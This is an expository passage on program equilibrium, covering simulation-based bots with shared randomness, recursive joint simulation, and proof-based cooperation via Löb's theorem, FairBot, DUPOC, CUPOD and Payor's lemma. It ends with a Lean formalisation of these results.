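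Suppose that whoever runs the game gives every player the same list, called `shared`, and also gives each player a separate list, called `private`. The following program is a correlated εGroundedπBot:

```
def CorrelatedPiBot(programs, shared, private):
    T = count_before_first_below(epsilon, shared)
    history = []
    for t in range(1, T + 1):
        shortened = shared[T + 1 - t:]
        moves = [run_public(p, programs, shortened, private)
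                 for p in programs]
        history.append(moves)
    return policy(history)
```

`programs` contains every player's source code, including the program's own. *T* is the number of entries in the shared list before the first one below ε. `run_public` works like `run`, with an additional check on the private list. `policy` is any strategy for a repeated game and can use the full history of everyone's moves.

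Suppose ε is 0.05 and the shared list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so *T* is 3. The program works out three rounds and then plays the fourth:

| Round | List each program receives | What each program sees before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, … | nothing |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.02, … | round 1 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | rounds 1 and 2 |
| 4 (the real game) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | rounds 1 to 3 |

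For round 1, the program removes the first three numbers and runs all three players' programs with the rest. Each simulated program finds 0.02 at the front of its list and makes its first move without running anything. For round 2, the program removes only two numbers. Each simulated program now has one number before 0.02, so it works out round 1 and replies to it. Round 3 works the same way with one number removed. Every nested run receives a shorter list than the run that started it, so no chain of simulations goes deeper than three. The three real programs compute identical histories because they all started from the same list.

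DepthBot's opponent could recognise the real game because the real game always had depth 2. Here a simulated program can work out which round it is playing, but not whether its caller removed any numbers from the list, so any round could be the real one.

The program as written repeats a lot of work because every simulated program recomputes all the earlier rounds. With three players, a program at depth 3 causes 63 runs, of which only 9 are different. At depth 19, the mean for ε = 0.05, it causes about 275 billion runs, of which only 57 are different. If the computer stores and reuses each result, the mean running time is finite. Otherwise, it is infinite for small ε.

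The programs also have to agree on more than εGroundedFairBots do, which Oesterheld described on AXRP as a drawback of the new design. Programs with different values of ε still halt, at the latest when they reach a number below all of those values, but their game no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game. They also halt against a program that, like the naive simulator, passes on the list without shortening it, provided that this program never runs itself.

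### What shared randomness makes possible

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. It applies to any payoffs that the players could get on average, including by coordinating on a shared random signal, as long as each player gets strictly more than their punishment payoff. If ε is small enough, some equilibrium of correlated εGroundedπBots gives exactly those payoffs. This covers everything in Tennenholtz's theorem except payoffs that give some player exactly their punishment payoff, and the programs don't need to compare texts. It also covers arrangements like the two drivers who toss one coin.

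The proof relies on the correspondence with a repeated game. Suppose all players but one submit these programs with the same ε. Then, whatever program the remaining player submits, as long as the programs halt, each player's expected payoff equals a weighted average of their payoffs over the rounds of a repeated game. A player therefore can't gain more by deviating than they could in a repeated game, so the usual punishments for repeated games work. In the game with fines, player 1 fines whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected.

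Private random numbers could prevent this match, because a simulation of a program uses the simulating player's private list instead of the program's own. `run_public` therefore returns a special mark instead of an action whenever the simulated program reads its private list. Ideally it would return the mark only when the private numbers affect the action, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine this in general, whereas checking whether a program reads certain memory locations is easy. The equilibrium strategies punish any program that triggers the mark, so no player gains by randomising privately.

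Oesterheld gave an example of why this may be necessary. If there are 20 resources to steal and a thief chooses one at random, the other players may be able to stop the theft only by predicting which one. Filan objected that the rule seems hard to coordinate on, since players might reasonably think their private numbers are theirs to use. Oesterheld agreed the objection was fair. For example, a player might want private numbers to choose a password, which everyone could work out if the numbers were shared.

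Unpredictable choices also limit simulation when only one player can simulate the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) find that if the simulation reveals only the other player's probabilities, it no longer always improves the outcome for both players in games of trust.

### Without shared randomness

If there is no shared list, each program can use its own list in the same way, shortening it and passing it to every program it simulates. Cooper and colleagues call such a program an uncorrelated εGroundedπBot. It halts as reliably as the version with a shared list, but each program now computes a different history, and none of these histories has to match what happens in the real game.

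On AXRP, Oesterheld explained the result using an example with a third player, Alice. In one program's simulations, Alice defects and the other two players punish her together, but in the second program's simulations, everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first program therefore punishes Alice on its own while the second cooperates. If punishing her takes both of them, Alice can defect without being effectively punished.

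A game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces has this structure. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. A single lawyer costs that pirate 1 piece and can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

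With shared randomness, the pirates can cooperate until someone deviates and then hire lawyers. Suppose ε is 0.05. For every game in which a pirate first defects in the real round and gains 4, there are 19 in which the pirate first defects in an earlier round. In those 19, both other pirates have hired lawyers by the real round, and the defector loses at least 1. Full cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to ⅕.

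Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε in its list, then defects if the next number is below 0.75 and otherwise cooperates. The other pirates' programs shorten their lists only from the front and never remove the number that pirate 1's program uses. Pirate 1 therefore defects either in every simulation that a given program runs or in none of them. Simulating more rounds won't reveal that pirate 1 defects 75 per cent of the time, so a program can't match its punishment to that frequency. The two other pirates use different lists, so whether one of them sees a defection is independent of whether the other does, and of whether pirate 1 really defects.

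The following table gives pirate 1's average payoff if each of the other pirates responds as often as pirate 1 defects, which is the most they can manage:

| How often pirate 1 defects | The others respond with lawyers | The others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 75 per cent | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100 per cent | 9 | 14 |

Cooperating gives a payoff of 10. Lawyers deter a pirate who always defects, and defection deters one who rarely defects, but neither response, nor any mix of the two, deters a pirate who defects 75 per cent of the time. The pirates therefore can't sustain full cooperation with uncorrelated εGroundedπBots, and the full folk theorem doesn't hold.

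The same reasoning leads to a general condition. Suppose the players want to use strategies *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, which give player *i* the payoff *vᵢ*. Each other player *j* needs a punishment *Sⱼ*, which may depend on the forbidden action that *j* observes. For every player *i*, every alternative strategy *d* and every probability *q*, the punishments must satisfy

*vᵢ* ≥ *uᵢ*((1 − *q*)*sᵢ* + *qd*, (1 − *q*)*sⱼ* + *qSⱼ* for each other player *j*).

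Here player *i* deviates with probability *q*, and each other player independently punishes with probability *q*. Cooper and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of these programs meets this condition. They also prove that an equilibrium exists if a stricter version of the condition holds, in which each deviation lowers player *i*'s payoff by at least a fixed multiple of *q*.

Shared randomness matters less in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, so it doesn't matter whether two punishments coincide. The programs can reach any payoffs that the players can get by randomising independently, as long as each player gets more than their punishment payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and the game with fines are both games of this kind.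 In the game with fines, cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below ⅙.

### What counts as simulation

Other programs that rely on simulation can sometimes do better. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. If player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4, they end up with $4 and $2. Uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can't sustain this outcome, because player 2 gains by occasionally keeping everything.

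In the solution given by Cooper and colleagues, player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1 submits one that simulates player 2's program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times. If player 2 instead keeps everything with probability *q*, player 1 sends the money with probability (1 − *q*)², and player 2's average payoff is

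(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³.

This is below 2 for any *q* above zero, so player 2 can't gain. With only one simulation, the payoff would be (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), which reaches 2.25 when *q* is ¼. Player 1's program can run two simulations because player 2's program doesn't simulate anything.

Finding the limits of simulation requires a definition of programs that use only simulation. Under the definition that Cooper and colleagues adopt, a program is simulation-based if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and if every program it gives them as an opponent is either one of the submitted programs or itself simulation-based. It can supply any random numbers to the programs it runs. DefectBot qualifies because it doesn't use the other programs at all, and εGroundedπBots also qualify.

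Without the restriction on opponents, a program could detect features of another program's text without reading it. Suppose player 1's program contains a helper that cooperates only if its opponent's source includes a certain phrase. Player 1's program runs εGroundedFairBot against the helper. εGroundedFairBot runs the helper on its own source and copies the answer, except with probability ε. Player 1's program can therefore detect whether the phrase is there just by running its opponent, and could use this to defect against versions with an extra space.

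Even this wider class can't achieve full cooperation between the pirates without shared randomness. The proof excludes programs that run forever to punish someone, and it defines a program's depth as the length of its longest chain of nested simulations. If a player deviates only at depth *t* or more, another player's program can notice only if its own depth is at least *t* + 1. The argument then has four steps:

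1. Let *t* be the largest number such that pirate 1's depth is at least *t* in 75 per cent of games or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever this happens. If the others responded by defecting, pirate 1 would still average at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to use lawyers.
2. Both of them must hire one. Even if pirate 3 always notices the deviation, pirate 2 must notice it in at least 75 per cent of games to make it unprofitable. Pirate 2's depth must therefore be at least *t* + 1 that often.
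3. Now suppose that pirate 2 defects whenever their depth is at least *t* + 1. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's depth must be at least *t* + 2 in 75 per cent of games.
4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the largest such number.

Nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach without shared randomness, even for two players.

The players could also try to create shared numbers themselves. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings into one list. If the others choose their strings uniformly at random, no player can bias the result. But strings of finite length can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a maximum depth. A program that knew it was at that depth would know it was in the real game and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical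 to exploit, but they leave the question open.

### Recursive joint simulation

The players could all watch the same simulations instead of each running their own. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that has the code of all the agents, simulates their whole interaction, and shows them the simulation before they act. An agent here is any decision-making system that runs on a computer, from a short script to an advanced AI. Only the actions of the real agents affect the payoffs.

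Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires the simulation device to be available inside each simulation as well as in the real game. Otherwise, an agent that watches a simulation knows that it is in the real game. Its action can no longer influence its opponent, so it defects. To prevent an endless regress, each request to simulate has a small chance of failing, such as 1 per cent. When a request fails, the deepest agents act without seeing a simulation. The agents one level up watch them and then act, and so on up to the real game.

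Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting, for any number of players. When asked for a simulation, the device runs one with probability *p*. As with εGroundedπBot, the real game is the last round. It is round *k* + 1 with probability *pᵏ*(1 − *p*), which is also that round's weight in the repeated game. Any strategies therefore give the same expected payoffs in both games, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to this game.

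Suppose both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects gains 1 if it is in the real game. If it is in a simulation, the real agents will see the defection and get 1 each instead of 3. With a refusal probability of 1 per cent, defecting changes the agent's expected payoff by 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the refusal probability is at most ⅔, which is also the bound on ε in εGroundedFairBot.

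As in other folk theorems, some of the equilibria are unfair. For example, one agent could insist that whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10, it defects while the other cooperates, and punish any refusal. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice, because players have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and would probably do so only if they expected to gain.

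The calculation for grim trigger assumed that an agent should assign a probability of 1 per cent to being in the real game. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities in puzzles like Sleeping Beauty, where a person wakes without knowing whether they have woken before. The disagreement mostly concerns cases where someone faces the same situation twice with the same information. Here, an agent sees a different number of nested simulations at each level, so it never acts twice on the same information. Two of the three main methods therefore give the same probability, *pⁿ*(1 − *p*), of being *n* levels below the real game, however many simulations the agent has seen.

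If the device can run only a limited number of nested simulations, an agent may be able to work out which level it is in. Suppose the limit is three and each simulation runs with probability 0.8. All three run 51 per cent of the time, and an agent that sees all three knows it is in the real game and defects. An agent that sees two can foresee this, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning continues down to the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation therefore unravels as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

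### Telling simulation from reality

Both recursive joint simulation and the programs of Cooper and colleagues work only if an agent can't tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objection that an agent could in principle always tell, for example because a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious and a conscious one could tell the difference. They reply that an AI agent learns about its surroundings only through a stream of bits, which a simulation can also supply. Even if advanced AI could always tell, simple programs can't, since programmers routinely test them without the programs detecting it.

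They take the practical difficulties more seriously. In their easiest example, Alice and Bob would each donate a large sum to the same organisation if the other did. Alice and Bob authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each submits a program that takes a list of earlier simulated donations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and pays the amounts from the top level. If her computer is secure, the programs receive only the list, so they cannot identify the real run.

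Now suppose the programs must make the payments themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. Cecile would have to build copies of the banking systems that the programs couldn't distinguish from the real ones, including all the information in the accounts. The more an agent interacts with the outside world before it acts, the more of that world a simulation has to reproduce.

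## Proving cooperation instead of simulating it

A program can predict what another program will do without running it, by proving a theorem about its code. For example, DefectBot returns D for every input, so a short proof shows that it defects against everyone. A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check a proof, and it can search for one by checking every text up to some length.

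### A program that looks for a proof of its own output

Slepnev studied what happens when a program searches for proofs about itself. Posting online as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, he described a program that works like this:

```
def Main():
    if provable("Main() == 1", limit):
        return 1
    if provable("Main() == 2", limit):
        return 2
    if provable("Main() == 3", limit):
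        return 3
    return 0
```

`provable` goes through every text of up to `limit` characters and returns True if one of them proves the statement. There are finitely many such texts, so `Main` always halts.

If the limit is large enough, `Main` returns 1. A reader might expect it to return 0, because a proof that it returns 1 seems to have to show that the first search succeeds, which means showing that there is a proof that `Main` returns 1, and so on without end.

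The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma provides:

ψ: "If this sentence has a proof, then `Main` returns 1."

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. A longer proof can quote that proof, check it line by line and conclude that ψ has a proof. Together with ψ itself, this proves that `Main` returns 1. The first search finds this longer proof, so `Main` does return 1.
2. Step 1 shows that if ψ has a proof, then `Main` returns 1. This is exactly what ψ states, so step 1 is a proof of ψ.
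3. So ψ has a proof, and by step 1, `Main` returns 1.

Slepnev's full version has twelve steps and tracks proof lengths, since a proof that quotes and checks another proof is longer than the one it quotes. His ψ refers only to proofs of up to *n*₁ characters. This limit must be large enough to include the proof of ψ in step 2, and `Main`'s own limit must be larger than *n*₁. Raising *n*₁ barely lengthens the proof of ψ, because even a huge number takes few digits to write.

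The same argument doesn't show that `Main` returns 2. Step 1 relies on `Main` returning 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it will. A proof that `Main` returns 2 would make it return 2 only if its search for a proof that it returns 1 had already failed. If `Main` searched first for a proof that it returns 2, it would return 2.

### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's argument follows the proof of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □*P* for "S proves *P*". The arrow → means "if … then". Löb's theorem says:

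If S proves □*P* → *P*, then S proves *P*.

For Slepnev's program, *P* is "`Main` returns 1". If we ignore the limits on proof length, □*P* → *P* follows from the first two lines of the function.

The condition is strong enough to be useful because S itself has to prove □*P* → *P*. Even if everything S proves is true, by Löb's theorem it can prove □*P* → *P* only for statements that it proves anyway. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

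The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If S proves *A*, then S proves □*A*.
- S proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*).
- S proves □*A* → □□*A*.

Now assume that S proves □*P* → *P*. S then proves each of these lines:

| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → *P*) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → *P*) | line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □*P*) | line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □*P* | line 3, since □ψ → □□ψ |
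| 5 | □ψ → *P* | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | ψ | lines 5 and 1 |
| 7 | □ψ | line 6 |
| 8 | *P* | lines 7 and 5 |

The proof introduces the self-referential sentence in line 1 and uses it again in line 6, where S has proved the right-hand side of line 1 and can therefore conclude ψ. It needs the assumption about *P* only in line 5.

### FairBot

FairBot applies the same kind of search to its opponent:

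```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if provable("the opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

This version has no limit on proof length, so a real computer would search forever if no proof existed. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, which is true or false whether or not anyone can compute the answer.

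FairBot cannot be exploited if its proof system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and soundness guarantees that the opponent does. It therefore defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, whose code makes the proof easy.

Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself, and let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S proves *P*, FairBot has the proof it needs to cooperate, so *P* is true. S can prove this implication, □*P* → *P*, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, S then proves *P*, so both copies cooperate and each gets 3. Since FairBot is unexploitable, this is an equilibrium. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the result as a proof of concept that programs, which can be transparent to each other in a way that people can't, can cooperate where classical game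 theory predicts defection.

One statement describes both players here, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". They also give a proof for two different implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let *A* be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and *B* be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. FairBot₂ cooperates if it can prove *A*, and FairBot₁ cooperates if it can prove *B*. So S proves □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
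2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains all that is needed to prove *A* and to prove *B*. So S proves □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. Combining these, S proves □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves "*A* and *B*".

This argument does not require the two programs to have identical text. They can differ in spacing, comments or even programming language, though any of these differences would make two CliqueBots defect.

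The programs can also use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues explain that they will still cooperate if both systems prove everything that some common system S proves, S can prove that they do, and Löb's theorem applies to S. The two systems can even contradict each other. The programs would still cooperate if one added to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other added the axiom that it is inconsistent.

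The program with the false axiom can be exploited, though. An opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1 will defect, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates. The program therefore finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, cooperates itself, and gets 0.

### Why the circle closes

The naive simulator never halts against its copy, because each run waits for an inner run to finish. FairBot can prove something about its opponent's search without carrying it out. The proof needs only the fact, visible in the opponent's code, that the opponent cooperates if its search succeeds. The proof also doesn't have to contain itself, because ψ describes itself without quoting itself in full, just as a quine contains a template instead of its whole text.

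The naive simulator's code also leaves open which action two copies take. FairBot's code requires that *P* ↔ □*P*, where *P* is again "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Löb's theorem shows that S has a proof of *P*, which rules out mutual defection, since the two copies would defect only if S had no such proof. Barasz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to FairBot's rule, which requires a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

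Few people anticipate this result. Critch and colleagues presented the version of FairBot with limited proof length to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95 per cent predicted that the search would find no proof and the program would defect against its copy. Most of them expected an infinite regress of proofs about proofs.

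### Proofs of limited length

A program that searches for proofs needs a limit on their length if it has to halt. FairBot with a limit of *k* characters is called DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is unexploitable whatever the limit, since a short proof is as reliable as a long one. But a limit that is too small can prevent it from cooperating. DUPOC(10) defects against CooperateBot, because a proof that CooperateBot cooperates doesn't fit in ten characters.

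Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to DUPOC, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that the proof fits the budget. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), Critch proved a version that takes length into account. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and write □ₖ for "S has a proof of at most *k* characters". In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the bounded theorem says:

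If S proves that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some number, then *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters for every large enough *k*.

Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, DUPOC(*k*) finds it and cooperates. S can prove this implication from the code, so the theorem applies, and the two copies cooperate when *k* is large enough.

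The proof of the bounded theorem must show that the steps of Löb's argument fit within the budget. The step that adds the most length is from □ψ to □□ψ, where one proof checks another. Critch and colleagues assume that the checking proof is at most a constant number of times as long as the proof it checks. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the system they use, in which the length of the checking proof can grow as fast as the 16th power of the length of the proof it checks.

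Even this fits within a large budget, because the argument checks only proofs that are very short compared with *k*. These proofs have to mention *k*, but a budget of a billion takes only ten digits to write in decimal. Their length therefore grows roughly like a power of the number of digits in *k*, while the budget grows like *k* itself. The budget eventually becomes large enough for the whole argument, but the theorem gives no value of *k* at which this happens. Critch and colleagues list calculating the required lengths as an open problem.

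The two programs don't need equal budgets. Suppose DUPOC(*k*) meets DUPOC(*m*), where *m* is larger. If some proof slightly shorter than *k* shows that both cooperate, a few more lines turn it into the proof that each program needs. Both searches find these proofs, because DUPOC(*m*) also checks every text that DUPOC(*k*) checks. It is therefore enough for the smaller budget to cover the Löb argument, including writing out the number *m*. Slepnev also allowed for different limits and different proof systems in his analysis of two programs.

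Searching every text takes an enormous amount of time. The search that Critch and colleagues describe uses Python's 100 printable characters, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 50 characters. Oesterheld considers simulation more efficient for this reason. Critch and colleagues reply that the result doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs check the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Changing the order doesn't help against DefectBot, because there is no proof that it cooperates. DUPOC would have to check every text unless its programmer also let it stop when it finds a proof that the opponent defects.

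The approach also works for programs that act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. With a large enough search budget, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. For *q* = 0.95, these figures are 90 per cent and 90.25 per cent.

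### The action that needs a proof

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", exchanges the two actions:

```
def CUPOD(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if provable("the opponent defects against me", k):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

CUPOD never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. But an opponent can exploit CUPOD if CUPOD's search for a proof fails. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD(10), which cooperates with DefectBot because no proof of DefectBot's defection fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

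CUPOD appears more cooperative than DUPOC, since it cooperates whenever it is in doubt. One might therefore expect two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two DUPOCs. With large enough budgets, the opposite happens:

| | Default action | Searches for a proof that the opponent | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | D | cooperates | both cooperate, 3 each |
| **CUPOD** | C | defects | both defect, 1 each |

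The proof for CUPOD is the same as for DUPOC. Let *p*(*k*) be "CUPOD(*k*) defects against its copy". If this has a proof within the budget, CUPOD(*k*) finds it and defects, which makes *p*(*k*) true. By the bounded theorem, the proof exists once *k* is large enough. When one of these programs meets its copy, Löb's theorem leads both to take whichever action they need a proof for, whether that is cooperation or defection. They take the default action only if the budget is too small.

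Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions might behave similarly. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their internal workings to each other, a prediction of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before they become transparent.

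Critch and colleagues also describe a "cooperative affidavit" that two DUPOC-like institutions could sign, predicting that both will cooperate, since each has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. The affidavit does not enforce anything, and its argument is circular, but the policies make the prediction come true. They conjecture that Löb's theorem has a similarly direct proof, which would refer to itself as a whole instead of using ψ. It would begin "This is a proof of *P*", infer that *P* is provable, and conclude *P* from the assumption that □*P* → *P*.

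### "If I cooperate, so does my opponent"

DUPOC has to prove outright that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also study a program that needs only a conditional statement:

```
def CIMCIC(opponent_source):
    me = own_source()
    if provable("if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates with me", k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". Its condition is also true if CIMCIC defects, because an "if … then" statement in logic is true whenever its first part is false. CIMCIC still can't be exploited, because it cooperates when it finds a proof of the condition, which makes the first part true. The proof system is sound, so the condition is true as well, and the opponent must therefore cooperate too.

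Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, though one might expect a stand-off in which each cooperates only if the other will. Against an exact copy, the condition becomes "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC". This has the form "if *P*, then *P*", which has a very short proof, so both cooperate. Critch and colleagues also use the bounded theorem to prove that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

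The condition is less trivial when the opponent's code is different. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a 2023 post by James Payor, points out that to prove the opponent cooperates whenever the program does, one has to rule out the program cooperating for a reason the opponent can't verify. Payor therefore weakens the condition to "if my cooperation is provable, then the opponent cooperates".

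A lemma by Payor gives a simple proof of cooperation for a whole group of programs with a condition of this kind. It appears in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove □*x* → *x*. Everyone then cooperates if S proves □*x* → *x*, so S can prove from their code that

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

Payor's lemma says that S then proves *x*. The proof takes five lines:

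| | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | true for any *x* |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | line 1 |
| 3 | □*x* → *x* | line 2 and the programs' code |
| 4 | □(□*x* → *x*) | line 3 |
| 5 | *x* | line 4 and the programs' code |

Critch (2023) argues in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* that this is easier to explain in words than Löb's theorem. The programs will cooperate if they can verify that a proof of everyone's cooperation would make everyone cooperate. Such a proof would have this effect because it would also establish the weaker condition that each program checks. The programs can follow this reasoning themselves, so they all cooperate.

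The proof doesn't need the sentence ψ, because *x* already has the circular structure the argument needs. It also doesn't use □*A* → □□*A*. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the proof therefore works in weaker logics than Löb's theorem does. Löb's theorem still gives a quick proof that no opponent can exploit these programs. If one of them cooperates, S proves □*x* → *x*. By Löb's theorem, S then proves *x*, so everyone cooperates.

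Payor prefers this approach because he wants a program to cooperate based on how its own cooperation affects its opponent. FairBot instead looks for a proof of what the opponent will do regardless. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, he also sketches a version that searches for longer and longer proofs, up to a limit. He claims that two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough and otherwise both defect.

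Slepnev's two programs use a stronger condition than CIMCIC. Each cooperates if it can prove that it and its opponent will take the same action. A proof of this makes both programs cooperate, so the statement is again self-fulfilling. Against DefectBot, such a program finds no proof and defects. It then does take the same action as DefectBot, but it could never have proved this, because a proof would have made it cooperate.

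A small change in the condition can make the opponent irrelevant. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It was meant to pre-empt exploitation, and Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the condition is true because its "if" part is false, and if DIMCID proves the condition, it defects. "DIMCID defects" is therefore self-fulfilling whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC doesn't have this problem because it cooperates when it finds a proof, and its condition can then be true only if the opponent cooperates.

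The result also settles what happens when DUPOC meets DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and DUPOC defects too.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they meet with the same large budget, but they couldn't prove it. The bounded theorem doesn't seem to help, because neither program searches for a statement that would obviously become true if the program proved it. For example, if DUPOC proved that CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC would cooperate, but this wouldn't show that CUPOD does.

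An argument from symmetry looks more promising, but it has a gap. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions exchanged, so one would expect them to take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so CUPOD would have to cooperate and DUPOC defect, as conjectured. But Critch and colleagues explain that the programs are not perfect mirror images, because both use the same proof checker, in which C and D are not exchanged. If the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof that a program returns 0 might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image returns 1. For some proof-length budgets, one search could then succeed while the other failed.

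Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by constructing a proof system that treats the actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that the two symbols stand for 0 and 1 in one order or the other. The system includes this axiom with the symbols in both orders, and the length of a proof is the total number of symbols in it. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

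The programs' names also need care, because a statement would normally refer to DUPOC by its Gödel number, which contains neither action symbol. Exchanging C and D would leave that number unchanged, so the statement would still be about DUPOC instead of CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build both names from the smaller of the two programs' Gödel numbers and the two action symbols, whose order determines which program the name refers to. Exchanging the symbols then turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

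The proof is now short:

1. DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". Exchanging C and D turns this into "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is the statement that CUPOD tries to prove.
2. Any proof of one statement becomes an equally long proof of the other. Since the budgets are equal, either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable.
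4. Both searches therefore fail and both programs take their default actions. DUPOC defects and gets 4, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does. The result holds for every budget, so giving both programs more time to search doesn't protect CUPOD. But it applies only to this proof system, whereas Critch and colleagues posed the question for a broad class of systems. Step 2 could fail in a system where one action has shorter proofs than the other.

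The method also shows that any program and its mirror image take opposite actions against each other. Swapping C and D in any two programs reverses the action each takes against the other. In this system, two CUPODs therefore defect at exactly the budgets where two DUPOCs cooperate.

### Checking the results by computer

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An earlier Lean project had covered programs with unlimited proof searches, but theirs is the first they know of to include budgets. Their project has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months.

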